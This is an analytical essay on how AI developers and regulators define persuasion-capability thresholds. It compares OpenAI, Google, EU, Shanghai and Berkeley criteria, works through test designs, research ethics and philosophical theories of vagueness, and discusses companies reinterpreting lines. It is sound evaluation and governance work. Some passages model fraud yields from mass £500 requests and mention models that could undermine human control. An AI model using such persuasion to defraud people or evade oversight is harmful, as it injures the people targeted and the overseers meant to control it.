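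The table compares six proposals: the Critical level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), Google's critical level, the EU's ban in Article 5, Shanghai AI Lab's yellow line, the Berkeley threshold for fraud, and Linch's tier for models that match the best humans. Linch doesn't offer that tier as a threshold, but others might use it as one. "Empty" means the proposal doesn't fill the blank, and "no figure" means it fills the blank with words but no number.

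| Blank | OpenAI, Critical | Google | EU, Article 5 | Shanghai | Berkeley, fraud | Linch, best humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadees | Anyone | People in "identified high stakes contexts" | The people affected, usually judged by their average member | Recruited people, or an AI model | Targets of fraud | Empty |
| Share who give in | "Almost" all; no figure | "Systematically"; no figure | None needed | 60% | Empty | Empty |
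| Belief or act | Any act | Beliefs and behaviour; none named | A decision they would not otherwise make | Any move the right way on a 10-point scale | Revealing sensitive information | Depends on the field |
| Cost to them | Against their "natural interest"; no figure | Empty | Significant harm, to them or others; no figure | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Contact | Empty | "Over the course of interactions"; no figure | Empty | More than five turns | Empty | Empty |
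| Tools | Articles or conversation, with tailored prompts and training | Add-ons that users are likely to build | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Text chat | Empty | Empty |
| Baseline | Empty | A world without generative AI | An undistorted decision | The person's first rating | Existing techniques | The best humans in the field |
| Resulting harm | Hundreds of billions of dollars, or many people killed or badly hurt | "Severe scale"; no figure | Significant harm; no figure | Empty | Successful fraud; no figure | Empty |

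None of the six definitions quantifies the cost to the persuadee, and only Shanghai AI Lab's gives numbers for the share and the contact. Its threshold is the easiest to test, but it specifies neither the cost nor the harm. Google's level requires severe harm but gives testers no numbers to use. Article 5 can leave gaps because a court fills them in for each case. The harm figure in OpenAI's column comes from its framework's general definition of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI never explained how a model that could convince almost anyone would cause that much harm.

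The row for tools would be fairly easy to fill. For the dangers it still tracks, OpenAI tests a model at its most capable settings, in a version that almost never refuses, and with the best add-on software available. If outsiders will be able to retrain the model, OpenAI says the test should allow for that too. A persuasion test could likewise give the model web search, a realistic voice and a file on each person it tries to persuade.

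### Turning "almost anyone" into a test

OpenAI's Critical level becomes testable once someone chooses a population and three numbers. Let q be the share of people who must give in, c the cost of the act to each of them, and t the time the model has to persuade them. The model reaches the level if

share who perform an act costing c within time t ≥ q.

Suppose a model talks for an hour with each of 3,000 randomly chosen adults. It asks 1,000 of them for £1, another 1,000 for £20 and the rest for £500. In this invented example, 60% of the first group pay, 25% of the second and 4% of the third. The table shows whether the model has reached the level for different choices of q and c.

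| Share required (q) | £1 (60% paid) | £20 (25% paid) | £500 (4% paid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | No | No | No |
| 50% | Yes | No | No |
| 20% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The model behaves identically in all 12 cells. It falls short on any ordinary reading of "almost anyone", because 40% of people wouldn't give it even £1. But the £1 requests raised £600, the £20 requests £5,000 and the £500 requests £20,000, so a fraudster would choose the £500 request even though nearly everyone refused it. A high q makes sense for dangers that need almost everyone to give in, such as a model winning over everybody who might expose it. For fraud, a low q and a high c would be a much better guide.

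The test also needs a comparison group, in which somebody asks for the money without trying to persuade anyone. If half of that group gives £1, the model accounts for only 10 of the 60 percentage points. Hardly anyone would give a stranger £500 on request, so nearly all of the 4% would be due to the model.

Setting c in pounds raises a further problem, because £500 matters much more to a poor person than to a rich one. Akbulut and colleagues had to deal with this on a small scale. In their policy studies, participants could donate from a bonus of £3 in the UK or ₹180 in India. In the finance studies, the UK stake was £1, a third as much, but the Indian stake was still ₹180. Setting c as a share of each person's monthly income would make the costs easier to compare.

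The choice of t could matter even more. If each conversation gave the model a fresh 4% chance of getting £500, then after ten conversations it would have succeeded with

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34% of people.

Real conversations are not independent in this way. Someone who has refused nine times will probably refuse again, though someone who has grown attached to the model may eventually agree. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test the effect of repeated conversations.

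### Three accounts of a person's interest

OpenAI's definition refers to people's "natural interest". Money is easy to count, but the amount someone spends doesn't show whether they acted against their interest, because people often pay for things they value. Suppose a retired teacher talks to a chatbot for an hour and then gives £500 to a donkey sanctuary. Evaluators would need to define "interest" before they could judge whether she acted against hers.

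Her interest might simply be what she wants now. A researcher could ask her before the conversation what she would like to do with £500, then see whether she does something else. Hackenburg and colleagues collected similar evidence in their donation experiment, where people rated their willingness to donate before they talked to anyone. But persuasion changes what people want. If earlier wants count, a doctor who talks a contented smoker into quitting has made him act against his interest. If later wants count, a model that really changes her mind hasn't made her act against her interest, and only one that pressures her into an act she still doesn't want could be Critical.

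Her interest might instead be what she would want if she knew the facts and had time to think. To find out, a researcher could tell her afterwards which of the chatbot's claims were false, wait a month and offer her the money back. Suppose that 30 of the 40 people who gave £500 in the invented example accept, along with 25 of the 250 who gave £20 and six of the 600 who gave £1. Then 3%, 2.5% and 0.6% of those asked would have acted against their informed wants, which makes the £500 request the most worrying.

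The delay and the corrections matter because people who have just been misled may report that they are well informed. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims were as closely linked as true ones to people's sense of having learned a lot.

Regret can still mislead. An investor may regret following honest advice because the market fell, while a convert to a cult may never regret joining. Linch's worry that AI could lock in people's preferences resembles the second case, because people whose preferences were thoroughly locked in would have no regret to measure. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving a similar group the same facts without the persuader. If only 0.5% of that group gave £500, most of the 4% probably would not have done so if properly informed.

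On a third account, some things are good for the teacher whether or not she wants them, such as health, safety, friends and enough money to live on. The evidence would be her bank balance and her health a year later, compared with those of similar people who never used the chatbot. This comparison works well for harms such as a heart attack or a lost pension. But somebody has to write the list and decide how much each item counts, and if money comes first, every gift to charity would count as a loss.

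Akbulut and colleagues say that whether an outcome is harmful depends on whether the change is against the person's self-interest, but their experiments didn't require them to decide what counts as self-interest. In the health studies, for example, neither supplement was clearly the wrong choice, so the results could show that the model changed people's decisions but not that it made people worse off.

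The informed account is probably the most useful for setting a threshold, at least where money is involved. Researchers can collect the evidence without first agreeing on what makes a life go well, and they can use the comparison group to find cases that measuring regret would miss. The choice of account hardly matters for death or financial ruin, because all three will nearly always give the same result.

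There is also a case for dropping the reference to interest. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to show them, truthfully, that it would benefit them. Binder thinks most persuasion works like this, and compares a good persuader to a financial market maker, who profits from trades that leave both sides better off. A sufficiently intelligent AI could be superhuman at finding acts that benefit both the person being persuaded and whoever controls the AI. It might never persuade anyone to act against their interest, in which case it would never reach OpenAI's Critical level.

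Most such bargains would be harmless, but some would hurt other people. An official who sells a state secret, retires rich and never regrets it has arguably served his own interest on all three accounts of interest. OpenAI named extracting secrets as a danger of a Critical model, yet its definition would miss this case. Google's level and Article 5 could both cover it, because both include harm to people other than the person the model persuaded. A threshold that did the same could use the persuadee's loss to measure how hard the persuasion was, and would not need an account of interest.

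### Why nobody can run the decisive experiment

An experiment to settle whether a model is Critical would be easy to design. Researchers would pick adults at random, let the model spend months trying to get their savings, and count how many handed them over. If the first 59 people all did, the researchers could be 95% confident that the model would succeed with at least 95% of adults. To be equally confident that it would succeed with at least 99.9%, they would need about 3,000 people, all of whom handed over their savings.

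No responsible ethics committee would allow an experiment in which a model tries to take people's savings. Akbulut and colleagues kept their stakes small for this reason, citing the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics from 1979. Asking for consent wouldn't help much, because participants would have to be told what the model will try to do, and they would then be on their guard or expect to get the money back. The experiment would also be harmless only if the model failed, so a committee would have to know the result before it could safely approve the study.

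Even experiments with small stakes require some deception. Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't look up the invented campaign groups. Afterwards, the researchers explained the deception in a video and a written text, then used a compulsory quiz to check that participants understood. No debriefing seems likely to make up for the loss of someone's savings.

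Researchers have tried simulating the people being persuaded or measuring a different outcome. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from FAR.AI, says human experiments are the most realistic but are expensive and face ethical hurdles, especially on harmful topics. It also calls simulated persuadees unrealistic. FAR.AI therefore measures whether a model is willing to attempt harmful persuasion, such as glorifying terrorism. This test harms nobody, but it can't supply a value for q because it doesn't measure how many people would have been persuaded.

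Researchers could raise the stakes well above £1 without hurting anyone by giving each participant £500 and seeing who the model persuades to part with it. A study of 1,000 people would cost about £500,000 in payments, which a large AI company could easily afford. People would probably give up a windfall more readily than their own savings, so the result might overstate the danger, but it would still be much more informative than a test with a £1 bonus.

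For anything larger, researchers have to extrapolate. Suppose they know only the first two results from the invented example, that 60% of people pay £1 and 25% pay £20, and want to predict how many would pay £500. If the share who pay falls by about 8 percentage points each time the amount doubles, nobody would pay more than about £170. If the share instead falls by 18% of its previous value with each doubling, about 10% of people would pay £500. Both rules fit the two known results, but a fraudster who asks 10 million people for £500 would get nothing under the first rule and nearly £500 million under the second.

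Testing more participants at £1 and £20 would not show which rule is right. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose own study used £1 donations, similarly say that AI's persuasiveness may differ for large or regular gifts, votes, or compliance with public-health policy.

Small-stakes tests are much better at showing that a model has *not* reached a level than that it has. A model that can't get 95% of people to give £1 to some cause almost certainly can't get 95% of them to give £500 to the same cause in the same time. OpenAI likewise says in its document for regulators that some tests can rule out a threshold but can't establish that a model has reached it. The AI that out-persuaded champion debaters converted 48% of opponents when they had nothing to lose by changing their minds, so it was clearly below any level with a q of 95%, at least for conversations of about 14 minutes. But this result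 doesn't rule out success after months of contact or with better tools. It is also weak evidence about other kinds of request, since a person who won't bother to give £1 to charity might put £500 into a scheme that promises to double it.

### What belongs to the model and what belongs to its use

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length. So it surpasses expert persuaders only if its speed counts as part of its capability, rather than part of how someone uses it.

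Speed within a conversation seems to be part of the capability. It directly affects the person being persuaded, a tester can observe it in a single conversation, and a fraudster would get it without extra effort. A developer could slow the model down, but that would be a safeguard, and a capability threshold should describe the model without safeguards.

As a safeguard, it would need more than an instruction to be brief. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the models how long their messages should be, some regularly wrote too much and others too little. The researchers had to reset the requested length every day, using the formula

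new target = (E − pM) ÷ (1 − p),

where E is the average length they wanted, M is the average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If they wanted 51 words and the average halfway through was 60, they would ask for (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words from then on. Even so, the final average was slightly above the target. A developer who wanted a reliable limit would have to enforce it in software.

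The number of simultaneous conversations depends much more on the user. It takes computing power, accounts, and access to the places where people talk, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect online platforms to tighten their identity checks as AI improves. They also cite evidence that the number of people who see a piece of content varies far more than how persuasive each viewing is. For a request that costs each victim c, a rough estimate of the damage is

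people approached × share who talk × share who then pay × c.

Suppose a fraudster uses the model from the invented example to approach 10 million people and ask each for £500. If everyone talks to it and 4% pay, the loss is £200 million. If only 1.7% talk to it, the reply rate Tadepalli reports for one election campaign, and the same share of them pay, the loss is £3.4 million, even though the model is equally persuasive.

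The q in a threshold should therefore be a share of the people who talk to the model, with the reply rate stated separately. If people who never reply counted as resisting, no model could score above 1.7% in a campaign like that one, however persuasive it was, and the test would mostly measure how people treat messages from strangers.

Developers haven't kept the two apart. OpenAI's 2023 scale defined persuasive capability partly by cost, rating models by the kinds of human persuasion they could make almost free. Google considers the scope of a release when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and notes that a small private release may be much less risky than a large public one. But it does this only for models that have reached a threshold, and the critical level for manipulation already requires severe harm, which depends on how many people the model reaches. Google's testers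 therefore have to assume an audience before they know the real one. If they assume too small an audience, Google will deem the risk acceptable without considering the scope of the actual release. It would be safer to assume the largest audience that a major customer, or a thief with a stolen copy, could plausibly reach.

Multiplying the effect of one conversation by the size of the audience may also underestimate the total effect, because conversations can affect each other's results. For Linch, persuasion includes attempts to reshape common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows that everyone else knows. If a model tells one depositor that a bank is about to fail, she may ignore it. If it tells all her neighbours on the same day, she may see them queuing outside the bank and join them, even if she never believed the model. Researchers who tested the model on strangers separately would miss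 this effect, however many people they recruited.

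## Whether the line is inherently vague

Suppose OpenAI had defined everything in its Critical level except the words "almost anyone", and a perfect experiment showed a model succeeding with 93% of adults. Some people would say the model can persuade almost anyone, and others would say it can't. No further experiment would settle the disagreement, because both sides would already agree on all the facts about the model.

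Philosophers call a term vague when it has borderline cases like this one. People who call a persuasion threshold vague often mean something else, and they tend to run four complaints together:

- *No number*: Google doesn't say how large a "substantial" change in belief is.
- *Borderline cases*: 93% of adults is neither clearly "almost anyone" nor clearly not.
- *Mixed scales*: one model gets £1 from 60% of people and another gets £500 from 4%, and the definition doesn't say which is more persuasive.
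- *Unknown harm*: Shanghai AI Lab's warning line is an exact score of 0.4, but nobody knows how much harm a model with that score would do.

Philosophers call a term vague when it has borderline cases, whether or not it includes a number. The threshold "95% of adults act against their natural interest" has many borderline cases, while "more persuasive than every debater in the 2026 contest" has hardly any.

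An unclear case may not be a true borderline case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese, but can find out by calculating his body mass index and consulting a chart of weight for height. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method could settle the question. Most uncertainty about persuasion is like the mother's before she does the calculation. Nobody knows what share of people Gemini 3 Pro could talk out of £500, but a good enough experiment would find the answer.

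Silk's *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law* also distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity and from having several dimensions. There may be no answer to whether a well-paid job with long hours is better than a badly paid one with short hours, but that alone doesn't make "better" vague. A developer can handle several dimensions by deciding how to weigh them or by setting a separate line for each. Ambiguity is even easier to resolve, since OpenAI could have just said whether a Critical model must get people to do *some* harmful act or *any* harmful act.

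OpenAI could not have clarified "almost anyone" in the same way, because the ordinary phrase has no exact meaning. It would have had to choose one exact reading (a precisification), such as 95% of adults.

### Lowering "almost anyone" one step at a time

The best-known puzzle about vague terms is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains don't make a heap either. The puzzle usually goes back to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997). The same reasoning works on OpenAI's Critical level:

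1. A model that can persuade 99% of adults can persuade almost anyone.
2. If a model that persuades a given share of adults can persuade almost anyone, so can a model that persuades one percentage point fewer.
3. Therefore a model that persuades 98% can persuade almost anyone, and so can one that persuades 97%, and so on. After 98 steps, a model that persuades 1% of adults can persuade almost anyone.

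The second premise seems to be the false one, since the conclusion is absurd and the first premise is hard to deny. But rejecting it seems to mean that there is an exact point, perhaps between 91% and 90%, where "can persuade almost anyone" stops being true of a model. The argument works just as well if each step removes one person instead of a percentage point. Some people might accept that a percentage point could matter, since it is 500,000 people in a country of 50 million adults, but it is very hard to believe that one person makes the difference.

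The argument also works upwards. A model that persuades 1% of adults isn't Critical, and one more percentage point never makes a model Critical, so a model that persuades 99% isn't Critical either. Developers are more likely to fall for this version, because each new model may be only slightly more persuasive than the last, which they judged safe. A company could therefore go from a harmless model to a Critical one without any release seeming like the time to stop. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sees the same pattern in an unwelcome task that can always wait until tomorrow, and in a dieter who knows that one chocolate makes no difference.

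### What the theories imply for choosing a cut-off

Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, think that vague terms have sharp boundaries but that we can't know where they are. On this view the second premise is false, and some exact share of people is the lowest that counts as "almost anyone". The way people use the phrase determines that share, but in too complicated a way for anyone to work out. Williamson argues that this kind of knowledge needs a margin for error, so we can know that a model is below the line only if slightly more persuasive models are below it too. A developer who accepted this would stop looking for the boundary and keep its models well below anywhere the boundary might be.

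Supervaluationists think the meaning of a vague term is unsettled between many precise readings. A statement using the term is true if it is true on every admissible reading, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose the admissible readings of "almost anyone" run from 90% to 99%. A model that persuades 99.5% of adults has then reached the level, and one that persuades 70% has not. It is neither true nor false that a model at 93% has reached it. The developer may choose any reading in the range, because the meaning of the term doesn't settle which one is correct.

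Under this theory, a company whose model persuades 93% could correctly deny that the model had definitely reached the level, but it could not correctly claim that the model had not reached it, because a statement can be neither true nor false.

Diana Raffman's theory has a similar practical result. She thinks a vague term has many equally permissible stopping places, all of them arbitrary, so two companies that drew the line for "almost anyone" at 92% and 96% would both be using the term competently. That is fine in conversation but awkward for a regulator who wants both companies to follow the same rule.

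According to degree theories, statements can be partly true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each step down from 99% makes "this model can persuade almost anyone" slightly less true, and the small losses add up. To show how such a scale might work, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* replaces a fixed threshold for "tall" with one that varies around 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. If the threshold for "almost anyone" varied around 92% with a standard deviation of 3 points (both invented numbers), a model that persuades a share s of adults would meet

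Φ((s − 92) ÷ 3)

of the possible thresholds, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 16% of them for a model at 89%, half for one at 92%, and 84% for one at 95%.

A developer could then strengthen its safeguards gradually as the figure rose. But somebody has to choose the 92 and the 3, which are far more exact than the phrase they are supposed to represent. Critics of degree theories similarly complain that these theories replace one artificially sharp line with infinitely many.

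Many degree theorists also treat a claim that several conditions all hold as only as true as the least true of them. Google's critical level requires a change that is systematic and substantial and that leads to severe harm. If the change were clearly systematic (0.9) and arguably substantial (0.6), but the harm were hardly severe (0.1), the claim that a model had reached the level would be true only to degree 0.1. Showing that the change was clearly substantial would not raise that figure.

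No theory of vagueness supplies the number at which the line falls. Silk argues that the choice between these theories matters less to law than philosophers tend to assume, and this seems right for AI thresholds too. Even if an epistemicist discovered that "almost anyone" means at least 91.3% of people, a developer would have no reason to add safeguards at 91.3% instead of 85%, because the danger need not begin where the phrase starts to apply.

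### The case that vagueness is harmless

A law that makes people adults at 18 replaces a vague word with an exact age because courts and shopkeepers need one, without implying that anyone grows up overnight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging such a replacement by its simplicity, how well it preserves the clear cases, and how fruitful it is. Defining "almost anyone" as 95% of people does well on the first two criteria. A cut-off of 94.7% would be needlessly precise, and 60% would include models that fail to persuade two people in five. The fruitfulness of 95% depends on whether it helps to prevent harm.

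Lawmakers also leave some rules vague on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* explains that they set exact speed limits but prohibit careless driving in general terms, because bad driving takes too many forms for one measurement. *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* defends such rules, using the example of an Ohio law about "reasonable speed" that a court considered in 1917. A driver passing a school in fog can follow such a law without knowing the exact speed at which driving becomes unreasonable. Likewise, a developer whose model had persuaded half its testers to reveal their passwords would not need a definition of "substantially" to see that something was wrong.

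Thresholds for other AI dangers use equally vague words. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets the High level for biological weapons at "meaningful" help to a novice, and one version of the High level for cyberattacks involves "reasonably hardened" targets. A model reaches High on self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career" engineer as an assistant. Google's thresholds for manipulation, biological weapons and cyberattacks all use the same words about expected harm at "severe scale".

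Companies can still apply vague thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 definition of Critical for cyberattacks mentions "many hardened real-world critical systems", and "many" is vague, but in September 2026 the company announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. Vagueness causes trouble only for models near the line, and a model can cross the whole borderline region between one test and the next.

### The case that persuasion is worse off

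Success at hacking is easier to check than success at persuasion. An exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) either gives the attacker control or doesn't, and a tester can rerun it to confirm. It will usually work on other computers running the same software, whereas an argument that persuades one pensioner may not persuade her neighbour. A single success at persuasion also proves little without a comparison group. Biological weapons are a closer parallel to persuasion, since nobody can safely check whether a model's advice would produce one.

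A model's persuasion score in one domain also does little to predict its score in another, as Google DeepMind found with finance and health. A developer may therefore need a separate line for each domain, and could easily overlook the domain a criminal will choose.

The amount of harm also depends on how society responds. Google cites social defences as a reason not to demand tighter security for manipulation, and it gives a similar reason for cyberattacks, where it expects automated defences and "social adaptation" to help. The two cases differ in degree, since a software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while people learn to distrust a new kind of scam slowly and unevenly. The same model might do severe harm in a country where banks transfer money instantly, and much less in one where they hold large payments for a day. A threshold based on ability alone would not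 reflect this difference, while the model could cross a threshold based on harm, like Google's, in one country but not the other.

These serious disadvantages concern measurement, mixed scales and the unknown link to harm, not borderline cases. "Almost anyone" is no vaguer than "meaningful", and research could make progress on the other problems but not on what a phrase means.

"Natural interest" is a harder case because it requires a judgement about what is good for someone. *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* treats value words in law, such as "reasonable" and "excessive", as indeterminate in a different way from truly vague words. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought such terms were not vague, because applying them requires working out a theory of the standard, which then determines where any necessary line falls.

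The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even the best theory of careless driving would not make one molecule of rubber the difference between a safe tyre and a bald one. A theory of what counts as acting against your interest would have the same limitation. If it meant doing something you would regret once you knew the facts, some amounts of regret would still be borderline.

### What each remedy would fix

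An agreed cut-off supplies the missing number and settles nearly all the borderline cases of the word it replaces. If companies and regulators agreed on 95% of adults, a model at 93% would clearly be below the line. An exact threshold need not be narrow. In *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, Lanius defends vague law but accepts that most arguments for it are really about generality, which means covering many kinds of case. "More than 1,000 deaths" is both exact and general, since it covers deaths from riots, refused vaccines or any other cause.

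Some uncertainty would remain because tests have errors. If a model persuaded 94% of 1,000 people, the plausible range would be about 92.5% to 95.5%, which includes the 95% cut-off. Testing more people would usually settle which side of the cut-off the model was on, but it would not show that 95% was the right cut-off. Developers might also learn to build models that persuade 94% of people.

Drawing several graded lines would make each mistake less harmful. To use invented numbers, a developer might monitor conversations more closely once a model persuades 50% of people, offer it only to trusted customers at 75%, and stop development at 95%. If the developer misjudged a model by a point or two, its response would then be slightly wrong instead of disastrous. Adding lines doesn't remove vagueness, because each line would still have borderline cases if the developer described it in words. The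 lower lines also have to lead to some action. OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels in 2025 because they "were not operationally involved" in its work.

A lower line that triggers closer study can be exact even when the upper line is vague, and most models would never need the difficult judgement about the upper one. OpenAI uses this approach for the dangers it tracks. It first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. Its safety group can then ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study.

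When a model reaches the alert threshold, evaluators who study it more closely must still judge whether it has crossed the vague critical level. The alert threshold may not be exact either, since Google allows it to draw on expert assessments as well as test results. A vague critical level also makes it hard to decide where to set the alert threshold.

Expert judgement works best for scales that combine more than one measure, because experts can weigh a small effect on many victims against a large effect on a few. OpenAI already bases its verdicts on "holistic judgment" as well as scores, and Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

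Experts can also interpret a vague word in light of its purpose. Silk discusses an example from the philosopher Scott Soames, in which a judge must decide whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers skateboards. The judge should probably allow them if the city wanted to reduce pollution, but keep them out if it wanted to prevent accidents on crowded paths. Similarly, experts could treat a 2-point shift as substantial in a close election and trivial in a choice between food supplements. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes this as a possible benefit of leaving a term undecided, since people can fill in its meaning as they learn more.

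In law, though, the person accused of breaking a rule doesn't judge the case. An AI company's experts usually work for the company that wants to release the model, and their earlier verdicts don't bind them as precedent might bind a court. *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* raises a related worry that when a rule uses value-laden words, the people who have to follow it may apply it differently from the officials who enforce it. Using outside experts would help, as would publishing the reasons for each verdict so that people could compare it with the next one.

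The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence or the wording leaves a case open. For example, "almost anyone" might reasonably mean anything from 90% to 99% of people. If critics have to show that a model has reached the level, the company can carry on until its model persuades 99%. If the company has to show that it hasn't, it must act at 90%. With a test of 1,000 people, it would have to act even earlier, at about 88%, because a higher score would leave 90% within the plausible range.

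Google has put a burden like this into one of its lower thresholds. A model reaches that threshold when it is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its surroundings, that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Google could word its manipulation threshold the same way.

Developers could meet this burden fairly easily today for the "almost anyone" level, at least for short conversations, because tests with small stakes can rule that level out. Meeting it for Google's level would be much harder, because nobody can run an experiment that rules out severe harm. A strict burden might therefore class every capable model as dangerous and stop distinguishing between them. Regulators would have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that threshold is also vague.

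### Reinterpreting the line as a model approaches it

A vague line is easiest to move when a company has the most to gain from moving it. Suppose a company has privately decided that "almost anyone" means 90%, and its new model persuades 91%. Delaying the release would be very expensive, and an employee correctly points out that 95% is also a reasonable reading. If the next model persuades 96%, someone can make a case for 98%. This can happen without lies or bad intentions, and OpenAI's unexplained switch from a "country-wide change agent" to "top human writers" may be an example.

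Revising a threshold can also be sensible. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It began rewriting its safety rules in 2026, as Astra came close to that level, and added protections. But a company that waits until a model is near the threshold is choosing its rules when it has the most to lose from strict ones.

The best protection is to publish exactly how the threshold will be interpreted before testing the model, and to announce and explain any later change. OpenAI already accepts a similar duty in another part of its framework. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

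A company can still be tempted to raise a published threshold, say from 95% to 98%. But outsiders can see that change and ask about it, whereas they have no way of knowing if the company has reinterpreted "almost anyone".
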